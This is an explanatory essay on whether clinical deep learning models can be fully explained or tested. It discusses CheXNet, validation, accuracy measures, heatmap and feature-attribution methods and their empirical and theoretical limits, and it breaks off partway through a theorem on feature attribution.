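# Can complex clinical algorithms be fully explained or fully tested?

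## What makes a clinical algorithm a black box, and what would it mean to explain or validate it?

A clinical algorithm is a procedure that turns facts about a patient into something a clinician can act on, such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a suggested treatment. Many are short enough to fit on an index card. For example, doctors often use CURB-65 to judge how ill a patient with pneumonia is. It gives one point each for confusion, a high level of urea in the blood, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over. Anyone can see why a patient scored 3, and because five yes-or-no questions have only 32 possible sets of answers, one person could check the score on all of them in an afternoon.

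Deep learning models can be neither fully explained nor fully tested. These programs contain millions of adjustable numbers, which a computer sets by working through many examples. Hospitals use them to read scans and to predict which patients will deteriorate, and some models now answer medical questions in plain language. They are called black-box models because people can see the inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. The two proposed remedies are to explain the model or to test it so thoroughly that nobody needs an explanation.

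### From pixels to a probability

*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a neural network that takes a frontal chest X-ray and returns a probability of pneumonia. The model is old now, but it is simple enough to follow from input to output.

The software first shrinks the X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 50,176 brightness values. The first layer of the network places a small grid of numbers, called weights, over one patch of the image, multiplies each brightness value by the weight on top of it and adds up the products. If three pixels have the values 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 and the weights are −1, 2 and 0.5, the sum is −0.2 + 1.6 + 0.25 = 1.65. If a sum is negative, the layer replaces it with zero. The layer repeats this patch by patch to produce a new picture that is bright wherever the X-ray resembles the pattern in the weights. Each layer has many grids and produces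 a picture from each one, and later layers do the same kind of calculation on those pictures.

CheXNet has 121 layers. The network reduces its last set of pictures to a single number, z, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), converts z to a probability of pneumonia between 0 and 1. A z of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a z of 1.5 gives 0.82.

Nobody chose the weights. Rajpurkar and colleagues started with the weights of a network trained on everyday photographs, then trained it on 98,637 X-rays, each with a label that other software had extracted from the radiologist's written report. The computer took 16 images at a time, measured how far the outputs were from the labels, and adjusted the weights slightly to reduce the error. One pass through the images takes about 6,165 of these adjustments. The standard network of this design has about seven million weights.

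### Why the weights are not an explanation

Each step is simple enough to do with a pencil, and a printout of all the weights would describe the network completely. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out that an engineer can define an image-recognition network in fewer than 100 lines of code, which students learn to understand. After training, the engineer also has every weight and can inspect any intermediate value. Yet they write that nobody can say how the network tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing at the weights.

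They argue that a short description is missing. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough for a player never to lose. Go has no known set of rules like that. People have written instruction books for it for centuries, but however many rules a player learns, the ones left out still matter a great deal. On this view, a person understands a system when it has a short description that still serves its purpose.

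*Mathematical Informatics* (2026), a work on the theory of algorithms, proposes defining an algorithm as a succinct and intelligible description of the programs that carry it out. A neural network's full list of matrices fails that standard, whereas a much shorter description would amount to a strong form of explainability. The definition contains a function that sets how much shorter the description must be, and different choices of that function give different answers, so there is no natural threshold at which a model becomes understandable.

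Making a network smaller isn't enough to explain it, either. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers had compressed networks for ImageNet, a standard collection of everyday photographs, to about 100,000 adjustable parameters without making them any more readable. They suspect the difficulty comes as much from the world as from the network, because describing what balloons or cats look like takes many details that can't be summarized briefly. But they allow that someone may one day find a suitable language for describing trained networks.

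For medicine, a lot depends on whether identifying pneumonia on an X-ray is more like noughts and crosses or more like Go, and it seems more like Go. Textbooks offer rules, such as looking for white patches where the lung should be dark. But Rajpurkar and colleagues note that pneumonia is often vague on film, overlaps with other diagnoses and can look like harmless changes, and that radiologists disagree about it considerably.

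### Secrecy, lack of training, and size

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) lists intentional concealment, technical illiteracy, and the model's size or complexity as different reasons for calling a model opaque. If a manufacturer keeps its design secret, disclosure solves the problem. If a doctor never learned what a weighted sum is, a course would help. Neither remedy makes a large model easier to understand. Rajpurkar and colleagues published CheXNet's architecture and training recipe, used a public set of images, and clearly knew how their network worked, but they still could not have worked out a diagnosis by reading its seven million weights.

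Hatherley and colleagues also use a distinction from the computer scientist Anders Søgaard. A network has *training opacity* when experts who inspect it cannot say how its weights resulted from the training data, and *inference opacity* when they cannot say why, in general, a given input leads to a given output. A radiologist who sees no pneumonia on a film that CheXNet scored at 0.82 faces inference opacity. If the manufacturer retrains the network on the same images in a different order and the new version scores that film at 0.40, engineers who want to know why face training opacity.

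The causes differ too. Training opacity arises because the final weights are sensitive to small changes in the data, including the order of the images. Inference opacity comes from size, since a person can keep only a handful of quantities in mind at once. A model can therefore have one without the other. A network with just two weights is easy to read, but if it was trained on thousands of shuffled examples, nobody can reconstruct how those weights reached their values. A decision tree (a nest of if-then questions) with a million questions is far too big to take in, though simple statistics of the data may account for each question.

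Most of the work on explaining clinical models concerns inference opacity.

### What counts as an explanation

A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training. CheXNet's was a heatmap over the X-ray, marking the areas that contributed most to the result. Heatmaps are a type of *feature attribution*, which scores each pixel or other input feature by its contribution to the output. The alternative is a model that is *interpretable by design*, meaning that people can see directly how it reaches its output, and CURB-65 is an uncontroversial example.

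It is less clear whether attention weights explain a model. These are numbers that some networks compute to set how much each part of the input counts. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review of software that analyses tissue slides, count them among the explanations built into a model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, cite attention as a warning, because researchers had assumed it was inherently interpretable before several studies cast doubt on whether it reflected what the models were doing. They advise treating "interpretable by design" as a claim that somebody still has to check. That seems right, and it applies to anything more elaborate than a points score.

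Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation concerns one output, such as the 0.82 for this patient's film. A *global* explanation concerns the model's behaviour as a whole. For a model that predicts deterioration on a ward, a global explanation might be a curve showing how the average predicted risk across all patients changes as breathing rate rises. The way predicted risk changes for an individual patient can differ greatly from that average, so a good global explanation doesn't supply a local one.

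The distinction between *faithfulness* and *plausibility* causes the most trouble. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it correctly describes what the model computes, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg, who write about software that processes text, use an invented example to show how much the two can differ. A system highlights the words it supposedly relied on, but it actually highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, follow the right answers more often and do better at their task, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

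A heatmap could mislead a hospital in the same way. If it happened to light up the lungs on films the model got right and the corners on films it got wrong, radiologists would do better with it but would be mistaken about what the model was using. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want to keep human judgement out of any measurement of faithfulness. They argue that people who could tell whether an explanation was correct would not need one. Innani and colleagues describe a more direct check for slides, which is to cover the region the heatmap marks and see whether the prediction changes. They use a separate test for whether a pathologist finds that region medically sensible.

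Faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, so it will fail to match the model on some inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and prefer to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

### What counts as validation

Innani and colleagues point out that "validation" means different things to machine-learning engineers, laboratories and regulators. The CheXNet team used its "validation set" of 1,672 patients to build the model, deciding when to make smaller adjustments to the network during training and which version to keep. A clinician who hears that a model did well on this kind of validation set may think somebody has tested it independently, when the result comes from data used to develop it.

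*Verification* checks that software meets its specification, for example that it loads the right patient's film, calculates correctly and doesn't crash. This covers nearly everything that can go wrong in a CURB-65 program but much less in a neural network, because no specification defines what pneumonia looks like in pixels. A network can do every calculation correctly and still give wrong answers because its weights are bad.

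*Internal validation* measures performance on patients whom the developers held back from the same source of data. Rajpurkar and colleagues split one collection of X-rays at random, with no patient appearing in more than one part. They then compared their network, CheXNet, with four Stanford radiologists on 420 held-back images. The network scored 0.435 on F1, a measure that combines how many cases a reader catches with how many of the reader's alarms are correct. The radiologists averaged 0.387, and the best of them scored 0.442. The claim that CheXNet exceeded practising radiologists was based on this comparison, which gives little evidence of how the network would perform at a hospital with other machines and other patients. That requires *external validation*, which tests the model on patients from places or periods that were not used to build it.

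Both kinds of validation usually run on stored records. In a *prospective study*, researchers fix the model first and then follow patients as they arrive, including those with blurred films or missing data. Even an accurate model may not help patients, because doctors might have caught the same pneumonias anyway or might ignore the alerts. A *randomised trial* tests whether the model helps by randomly assigning patients, doctors or whole wards to a group with the model or a group without it, then comparing patients' outcomes. Apart from chance differences, the groups then differ only in whether the model is used.

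### Sensitivity, specificity and area under the curve

Most of these studies report the same three measures. Here are ten invented patients, in order of the probability that a model gave them.

| Patient | Model's probability | Pneumonia? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.91 | yes |
| B | 0.78 | yes |
| C | 0.66 | no |
| D | 0.58 | yes |
| E | 0.44 | no |
| F | 0.35 | no |
| G | 0.31 | yes |
| H | 0.22 | no |
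| I | 0.12 | no |
| J | 0.05 | no |

Suppose the hospital raises an alert at 0.5 or above. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags. It flags A, B and D but misses G, so its sensitivity is 3 out of 4, or 75%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. Only C gets a false alarm, so its specificity is 5 out of 6, or 83%. If the hospital lowers the threshold to 0.3, the model flags all four patients with pneumonia, but specificity drops to 50%. The model's weights don't determine which trade-off is better, so somebody has to choose.

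The *area under the curve*, or AUC, summarizes performance over all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves, but the area is easier to calculate by pairing every patient who has pneumonia with every patient who doesn't and counting how often the sick one has the higher score. The patients in the table form 24 pairs, and the sick patient scores higher in 20 of them, so the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. A version of CheXNet that covered 14 diseases reached 0.768 for pneumonia, measured against the labels extracted from reports.

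None of the three measures shows how likely an alarm is to be correct. If only 60 of 1,200 patients had pneumonia, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same as at the 0.5 threshold, the model would flag 45 of the 60 patients with pneumonia and 190 of the 1,140 without it. Fewer than one alarm in five would be correct.

### The two claims

Sceptics about black-box medicine make two claims. The first is that nobody can make a complex model fully understandable. A *complete* explanation of CheXNet would have to be short enough for a person to grasp and faithful enough to predict the network's output on any X-ray. A *partial* explanation might be that covering the lower left lung lowers one patient's score from 0.82 to 0.30. This can be true and useful even if we learn nothing from it about the next patient.

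The second claim is that nobody can test a complex model on every input it may receive. *Exhaustive* testing is feasible for CURB-65, but CheXNet could receive far too many different images to test them all. *Sufficient* testing means trying a model on enough patients, of the right kinds, to put a trustworthy limit on its errors in a stated setting. What a hospital needs is a separate dispute. Someone could accept both claims and still think that a partial explanation and sufficient testing are enough, or that sufficient testing is enough without any explanation.

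Regulators have begun to voice a version of the second claim. In August 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asked for comments on a discussion paper about generative AI-enabled devices, which produce new text, images or other content in response to open-ended inputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the paper's statement that the range of inputs and outputs "may be too large for such testing to be practical". "Such testing" means extensive testing on a representative sample, so the doubt extends beyond whether every possible input can be tested. It is only a doubt so far, since the FDA's page for *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. It also concerns devices that take open-ended questions,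 and a network that turns one kind of X-ray into one number is much easier to sample.

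## Do heatmaps and feature scores show what a clinical model relied on?

Heatmaps and feature scores sometimes show what a clinical model relied on, but nobody can tell when they do from the heatmap or scores alone. Researchers have therefore built tests for these explanations, and most of the popular explanation methods fail at least one. These methods all vary the input, either mathematically or by running the model again, and measure how much the output changes.

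### Methods that use gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. *Gradient saliency* calculates it for every pixel:

saliency of pixel i = ∂S/∂xᵢ

S is the network's score for a disease and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i. If a toy model computes S = 2x₁ + 0.5x₂, the pixels' gradients are 2 and 0.5, which fully describe how the score depends on them. In a deep network, the gradient only describes the effect of tiny changes to one image, but a radiologist wants to know what would happen if a whole white patch disappeared. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Techniques* adds that gradient heatmaps don't distinguish pixels that support a diagnosis from pixels that count against it.

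*Grad-CAM* uses the last set of pictures inside the network instead of the pixels. Faruqui and Dubey (2026), in *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, write it in two steps:

α_c = (1/hw) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᶜᵢⱼ

H = ReLU(Σ_c α_c Aᶜ)

Aᶜ is one of the internal pictures, h and w are its height and width, and α_c is the average gradient of the score over that picture. The heatmap H adds up the pictures, each multiplied by its α, and ReLU replaces negative totals with zero. Suppose two pictures have α values of 0.5 and −0.2. At a spot where their brightness values are 4 and 1, the heatmap value is 2 − 0.2 = 1.8. Where the brightness values are 0 and 3, the total is −0.6, so the heatmap value is 0. In a network of CheXNet's design, the last pictures are only 7 by 7, so Grad-CAM produces soft blobs and can't outline a small nodule.

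*Integrated Gradients* deals with scores that level off. Suppose a risk score rises by one point as a blood marker goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. For a patient whose marker is 2 the gradient is zero, although the marker is the entire reason for the score. Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and averages the gradient on the way:

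IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As the input rises from a baseline of 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the change of 2 gives 1, the correct score. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline.

However, the scores depend on the baseline someone chooses. If the baseline is a black image, any black pixel scores zero because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. A collapsed lung shows up partly as an unusually dark area, so a black baseline could hide some of the evidence for it.

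### LIME and SHAP

*LIME* needs no access to the inside of the model. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, describe the version for images in five steps. The software divides the image into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. It makes many altered copies, typically 1,000, in each of which it replaces a random selection of patches with their average colour. It gives more weight to copies that are closer to the original, runs the model on all of them, and fits a simple weighted sum that predicts the model's output from which patches are present. The weights in that sum are the patches' scores. As a formula, LIME picks the simple model g that minimises

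L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where L is the mismatch between g and the real model f on the altered copies, π is the weighting by closeness, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

*SHAP* takes its scores from game theory, where Shapley values divide a payout fairly among players who earned it together. The score for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

F is the set of all features, and the sum runs over every subset S that leaves out feature i. The numerical example below uses an invented model that predicts whether a patient on a ward will deteriorate.

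| Findings | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Fast breathing only | 20% |
| Low blood pressure only | 30% |
| Both | 60% |

For a patient with both findings, either can be added first. Fast breathing raises the risk by 10 points if it comes first (from 10% to 20%) and by 30 points if it comes second (from 30% to 60%). The formula weights both cases by ½, so fast breathing scores 20. Low blood pressure adds 20 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so it scores 30. The scores add up to 50 points, the gap between 10% and 60%.

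These are correct Shapley values, but a doctor could still misread them. A doctor told that low blood pressure contributed 30 points might expect the risk to fall to 30% without it, but the model would give 20%. A different model with risks of 10%, 30%, 40% and 60% would produce the same scores of 20 and 30, and for that model the doctor's guess would be right. The scores can't show whether each finding raises the risk more when the other is present or whether their effects simply add up.

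Calculating exact Shapley values means running the model on every combination of features, which takes four runs for two features and more than a billion for 30. *Kernel SHAP* estimates the values from a sample of combinations. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as LIME with a particular formula for weighting the altered copies. Shapley values are the only scores that satisfy a short list of fairness conditions. Simple experiments had already exposed many problems with such scores before mathematicians proved limits on what they can reveal.

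### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heatmaps depend on the trained model at all. They took a network that recognises everyday photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one block at a time from the output end, redrawing the heatmap at each stage. By the end the network had lost everything it had learned, so a heatmap that reflected that learning should have become unrecognisable.

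Gradient saliency and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights changed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of gradient saliency that discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced nearly the same map whatever the weights were. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM, had the same problem. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without any training.

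After Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of the model, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But the plus and minus signs were scrambled, so the correlation with the original map dropped to about zero when signs were included. Integrated Gradients multiplies each gradient by the pixel's difference from the baseline, so the bird's shape remains visible even when the gradients are noise.

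They also trained networks on shuffled labels. The networks memorised these labels with over 95% accuracy on the training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. If a hospital retrained its model on randomly reassigned diagnoses and the heatmaps looked the same, they wouldn't explain how the model makes diagnoses.

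A follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), found that all the methods it tried that leave the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the weights were randomised, though the results depended partly on how the experimenters randomised them. Failing to respond to random weights is therefore a fault of some methods, not of heatmaps in general. But passing this test is very weak evidence that a heatmap is right, since a map can change when the weights change and still be wrong about both networks.

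### Heatmaps against radiologists' marks

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight heatmap methods on chest X-rays. They trained networks to detect collapsed lungs or pneumonia, then compared the heatmaps with areas that experts had marked. They measured the match by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every marked pixel above every unmarked one.

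On collapsed lungs, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained specifically to outline the collapsed area scored 0.404. A single fixed picture, made by averaging all the marks in the training and validation films and used for every patient, scored 0.142. Only XRAI, which scores regions instead of single pixels, did significantly better. On pneumonia, the fixed picture scored 0.465, and again only XRAI beat it, with 0.519.

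XRAI then failed the randomisation test on both sets of films. Guided Backpropagation passed it on both, although it had been the clearest failure in 2018. Arun and colleagues used a different standard from the earlier experiments. They counted a pass when the map from the scrambled network resembled the original no more than maps of two different patients resemble each other. Whether a method "passed the sanity checks" therefore depends on which version of the test was used and on what images.

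*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps from seven methods with radiologists' markings. Two radiologists marked ten kinds of finding to set the reference, and three others marked the same films to provide a realistic standard for the heatmaps. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference was on average 26.6% worse than the second group's, and its brightest point landed inside the marked area 29.4% less often. The gap in overlap was largest for lung lesions, at 76.2%. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM did 56.1% better than the radiologists.

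I would be a mistake to read these figures as measurements of faithfulness.

Localization tests show whether a heatmap marks the disease, but the network may have used something else. Saporta and colleagues' network detected support devices, such as pacemakers and tubes, with an AUC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. They acknowledge that it is difficult to know whether the network relied on something other than the device or Grad-CAM missed what it relied on.

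In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* (2025), a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted the slice with the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core. The maps were therefore of little use for finding lesions, but they may still have accurately shown what the network relied on.

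A more direct test checks heatmaps against the model instead of against a radiologist's judgment. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* describes a test that reveals the X-ray bit by bit, starting with the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest, and records how quickly the network's prediction recovers. Revealing pixels at random scored 0.683. Integrated Gradients scored 0.711 and a refined version of it 0.735, but Grad-CAM scored 0.594, below random. The study advises caution about this measure, partly because the scores did not match how focused the maps looked. A map's appearance is a poor reason to doubt a test of its faithfulness to the model. A better reason is that a related measure, based on accuracy, also ranked the methods differently.

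Developers can also train a network to produce heatmaps that radiologists like. Faruqui and Dubey trained chest X-ray networks with a penalty for Grad-CAM maps that extended outside boxes drawn by radiologists. The maps then matched the boxes better, with little change in accuracy. This may have made the networks rely more on the lungs. But when a network has been trained to make its heatmaps match the boxes, a match is weaker evidence of what the network relied on.

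### Shortcuts nobody suspected

Even with these flaws, heatmaps would be useful if they warned engineers about *shortcuts*, features that predict the label in the data but are not signs of the disease. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* by adding shortcuts to training images. In one experiment, they added a hospital tag, "MGH", to the hand X-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. They kept the resulting network only if adding the tag to other X-rays switched its answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, so they knew it relied on the tag. In other versions, the shortcut was a striped pattern or a slight blur in the background.

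When the tag was on the film, the heatmaps highlighted it. Their similarity to an ideal map, with only the tag lit up, ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. All the methods did poorly on the blur. They also gave false positives, since maps from a clean network that ignored the tag still had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted therefore couldn't be sure that the network was using it.

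The fault is harder to detect for an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and only has films without it. Adebayo and colleagues compared the faulty network's maps of such films with a clean network's, and concluded that the maps were not useful for detecting the fault. The two networks' maps did differ for three of the four methods, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39, which they class as weak. But an engineer normally has no clean network for comparison, and nothing in a map of an untagged film points to a tag.

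They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants who weren't told about possible shortcuts did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who were told, only the group given TCAV explanations rejected them. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also studies shortcuts that are unknown beforehand, but it uses a different way of scoring explanations, and its conclusions are more hopeful about the ability of some methods to detect them.

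Attribution works better for checking a suspected shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues recommend taking inputs that contain the shortcut and computing the map for the diagnosis it is thought to trigger. They cite a case in which LIME showed that a classifier, deliberately trained badly, identified wolves by the snow behind them. Poudel and Veksler (2026), in *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons*, cite chest X-ray models that attended to the edges of the film, scored well on benchmarks and then failed at other hospitals. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, want the field to give up post-hoc explanation as a way of earning users' trust, but they accept that the tools are useful for debugging.

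### Models that read patient records

Many clinical models take a series of diagnoses and laboratory results as input instead of an image. Fan and colleagues compared six attribution methods on such data from the MIMIC-IV database of hospital records. They trained three networks to predict each of three outcomes: death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. One network had no attention layers, the second was the same network with an attention layer added, and the third was a transformer, which is built around attention.

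Fan and colleagues scored each method by deleting features from about 1,000 patient records per task. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.8. If deleting the features that a method ranks as important lowers it to 0.3, *comprehensiveness* is the drop of 0.5. If deleting the supposedly irrelevant features lowers it to 0.7, *sufficiency* is the drop of 0.1, and a low value is better. The combined score is comprehensiveness × (1 − sufficiency), here 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. They also included a control that picked features at random.

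| Method | Combinations of network and task in which it beat random |
|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 9 of 9 |
| Kernel SHAP | 9 of 9 |
| Chefer (attention weighted by gradients) | 6 of 6 |
| GIM (gradients adjusted for attention) | 7 of 9 |
| DeepLIFT (changes from a reference input, layer by layer) | 6 of 9 |
| LIME | 6 of 9 |

Integrated Gradients also beat Kernel SHAP in seven of nine combinations and LIME in all nine. The Chefer method, which only works on networks with attention, beat Integrated Gradients in four of six. So attention did help, but only in the form the Chefer method uses. Fan and colleagues didn't test raw attention weights alone, so their results don't settle the long-standing concern that those weights misrepresent what a model computes. Attention also made DeepLIFT perform worse, and all three of its losses to random were on networks with attention.

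Adding an attention layer seemed to reduce accuracy only slightly. The network predicted length of stay correctly 58.2% of the time with the layer and 58.6% without it. Its F1 score for ketoacidosis fell from 0.168 to 0.057, but both versions were poor at that task.

The methods also differed in speed. Fan and colleagues estimate that explaining the predictions for all 137,778 patients in the mortality data would take 300 hours with SHAP and 64 with LIME. They estimate that Integrated Gradients is 36% faster than LIME, which would be about 41 hours, and that Chefer is roughly 15 times faster than Integrated Gradients, which would be under three hours. They advise against using SHAP and LIME on deep clinical models. That may be a little harsh on LIME, because they used only 200 altered copies per patient, but more copies would have made it even slower.

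Integrated Gradients beat random selection nine times out of nine, which is decent evidence that it detects something real about these networks. But this is only a comparison with random selection, and deleting half of a patient's laboratory results creates a kind of record that may never have appeared in the network's training data.

### Three lung CT models that agreed

Poudel and Veksler trained three networks of different designs to detect cancer on CT images from a public Iraqi dataset. The networks' accuracies were 98.61%, 97.91% and 93.75%. The correlation between any two networks' predicted probabilities was about 0.99, but the correlations between their LIME maps were 0.25, 0.24 and 0.22. Poudel and Veksler conclude that the networks reached almost the same answers through "fundamentally different visual reasoning".

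LIME itself could be the problem. *Green LIME* (2025) traces its instability to the random choice of altered copies, which changes the scores from run to run. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025) describes running LIME 20 times for each patient for this reason. If two runs on the same network correlated at only 0.25, the lung CT result would mean nothing. Poudel and Veksler don't report a repeat run, although the check is simple. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) runs LIME several times on one image and averages the rank correlation over all pairs of runs.

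If repeat runs correlated at, say, 0.9 instead, two networks that relied on exactly the same regions should also have produced maps that correlated at about 0.9. Random sampling noise could not then explain a correlation of 0.25.

Noise may well have affected the LIME scores, because these networks are so accurate. When a network gives one answer a probability close to 1, covering a few patches of the image hardly changes the output, so the scores are all close to zero and noise distorts them more. Rerunning LIME on these three networks would show how much the scores vary from noise alone.

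Even if the maps are stable, the networks may rely on similar tissue in real scans but react differently to the unnatural blocks of flat colour that LIME uses to replace patches. Lindl and colleagues tested the effect of the filling on a photograph of a sticking plaster. LIME failed to rank the plaster as the most important patch with any of the eight simple replacement colours they tried, but succeeded when another network filled the gaps with realistic background. Innani and colleagues raise the same concern about tissue slides, where blanked-out patches look unlike anything a pathologist would see.

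It also isn't clear that the different network designs caused the differences between the LIME maps. Arun and colleagues trained the same design twice from different starting points and compared the heatmaps. For collapsed lungs, the similarity ranged from 0.18 to 0.64 depending on the heatmap method, compared with 0.98 for two networks trained to outline the collapsed area. Poudel and Veksler would need to retrain each of their networks from a different starting point before attributing the differences to design. The low correlations show only that the LIME maps differ. The cause could be noise in LIME, the flat-colour patches, ordinary variation between training runs or a real difference in how the networks recognise cancer.

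They also found that LIME highlighted areas outside the lungs whenever a network was wrong. The accuracies fit a test set of 144 images, which would mean two, three and nine errors. A pattern in 14 errors is worth following up, but it is too little evidence to base a safety check on.

### Explanations that can be proved wrong

Schirris, Marcus and colleagues (2025), in *From Explainable to Explained AI*, argue that a heatmap is a measurement and not yet an explanation. They define an explanation as a statement in ordinary language that predicts what the model will do on new images. One example is "The model gives a higher risk when tumour cells mix with fat", which someone can check by finding such an image. A heatmap falls short of this definition because it doesn't show what about the highlighted patches matters to the model.

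Schirris and colleagues built a slide viewer that recalculates a model's score as the user moves a small window across the tissue, so that a feature gradually comes into view while most of the image stays the same. They tried it on a publicly available model that predicts risk in colorectal cancer from tissue slides. Analyses by the model's developers suggested that aggressive tumour features raise the score, while well-organised tissue and immune cells lower it.

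The claim about fat held up consistently. But the score rose when healthy glands entered the window, although it should have fallen, and glands with very high scores were common. Immune cells also raised the score in one example, though elsewhere they often went with low scores. Because of the glands, the model might overestimate the risk for a slide with little tumour and plenty of normal tissue. Grad-CAM helped by highlighting the glands, but moving the window showed that the explanation was wrong.

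They also tried to measure how good an explanation is. They gave GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model, a description of each of 132 image patches together with a proposed explanation, and asked it to predict whether the risk model had scored the patch high or low. An absurd explanation about cows and camels gave an AUC of 0.55, close to chance. A crude explanation, that tumour cells raise the score and immune cells lower it, gave 0.62, as did the detailed explanation from the developers' analyses. On the 29 patches with the most extreme scores, the crude explanation reached 0.77 and the detailed one 0.79, a difference well within the margin of error.

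Schirris and colleagues point out that GPT-4o's mistakes in reading tissue may account for part of the shortfall, and they tested only one model on a small set of hand-picked patches. But an AUC of 0.62 means that someone using the best available explanation would still often be wrong about what the model would do. The chest X-ray studies reported no comparable figure for any heatmap.

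## Is there a mathematical limit to explaining a complex model?

Mathematicians have proved that some kinds of explanation can't work for complex models, but none of the proofs rules out a faithful answer to a narrow question about one patient. The evidence so far against heatmaps and feature scores came from experiments, and a better method or a different network might have done better. A proof applies to every method and model that meets its assumptions, so readers need to know the assumptions as well as the conclusion.

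### A score of zero for a rising risk

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study attribution methods that have two properties. A method is *complete* if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its average output over a baseline:

Σⱼ Φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Φⱼ is the score for feature j, f(x) is the output for patient x, and E[f(X)] is the average output over the baseline, which can be one reference patient or the whole training set. A method is *linear* if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, it gives each feature the score that feature would get if its function were the whole model. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which is why many people consider them more reliable.

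An invented model with one feature shows the problem. It turns a patient's blood lactate level, which rises when tissues are short of oxygen, into a risk of deterioration. The baseline lactate is 1 and the patient's is 4. Here are four versions of the model.

| Model | Risk at 1 (baseline) | Risk at 3 | Risk at 4 (patient) | Risk at 5 | Score for lactate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 |
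| B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

With only one feature, completeness fixes the score at the patient's risk minus the baseline risk. Model A scores 0.20 − 0.20 = 0, although its risk is rising by 15 percentage points per unit of lactate. Model B, which ignores lactate, and model C, whose risk is falling, also score 0. Model D is identical to A from a lactate of 3 upwards, but its score is negative because its baseline risk is higher. All four scores are correct by the definition. A doctor who took zero to mean "lactate doesn't matter for this patient" would be wrong about A and C.

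The theorem makes this general. Choose a patient, a feature, a range around the patient's value (say 3.5 to 4.5) and two ways the output might behave within that range, such as rising and falling. A user sees only the attribution scores and has to decide which behaviour the model has. Whatever rule the user follows,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

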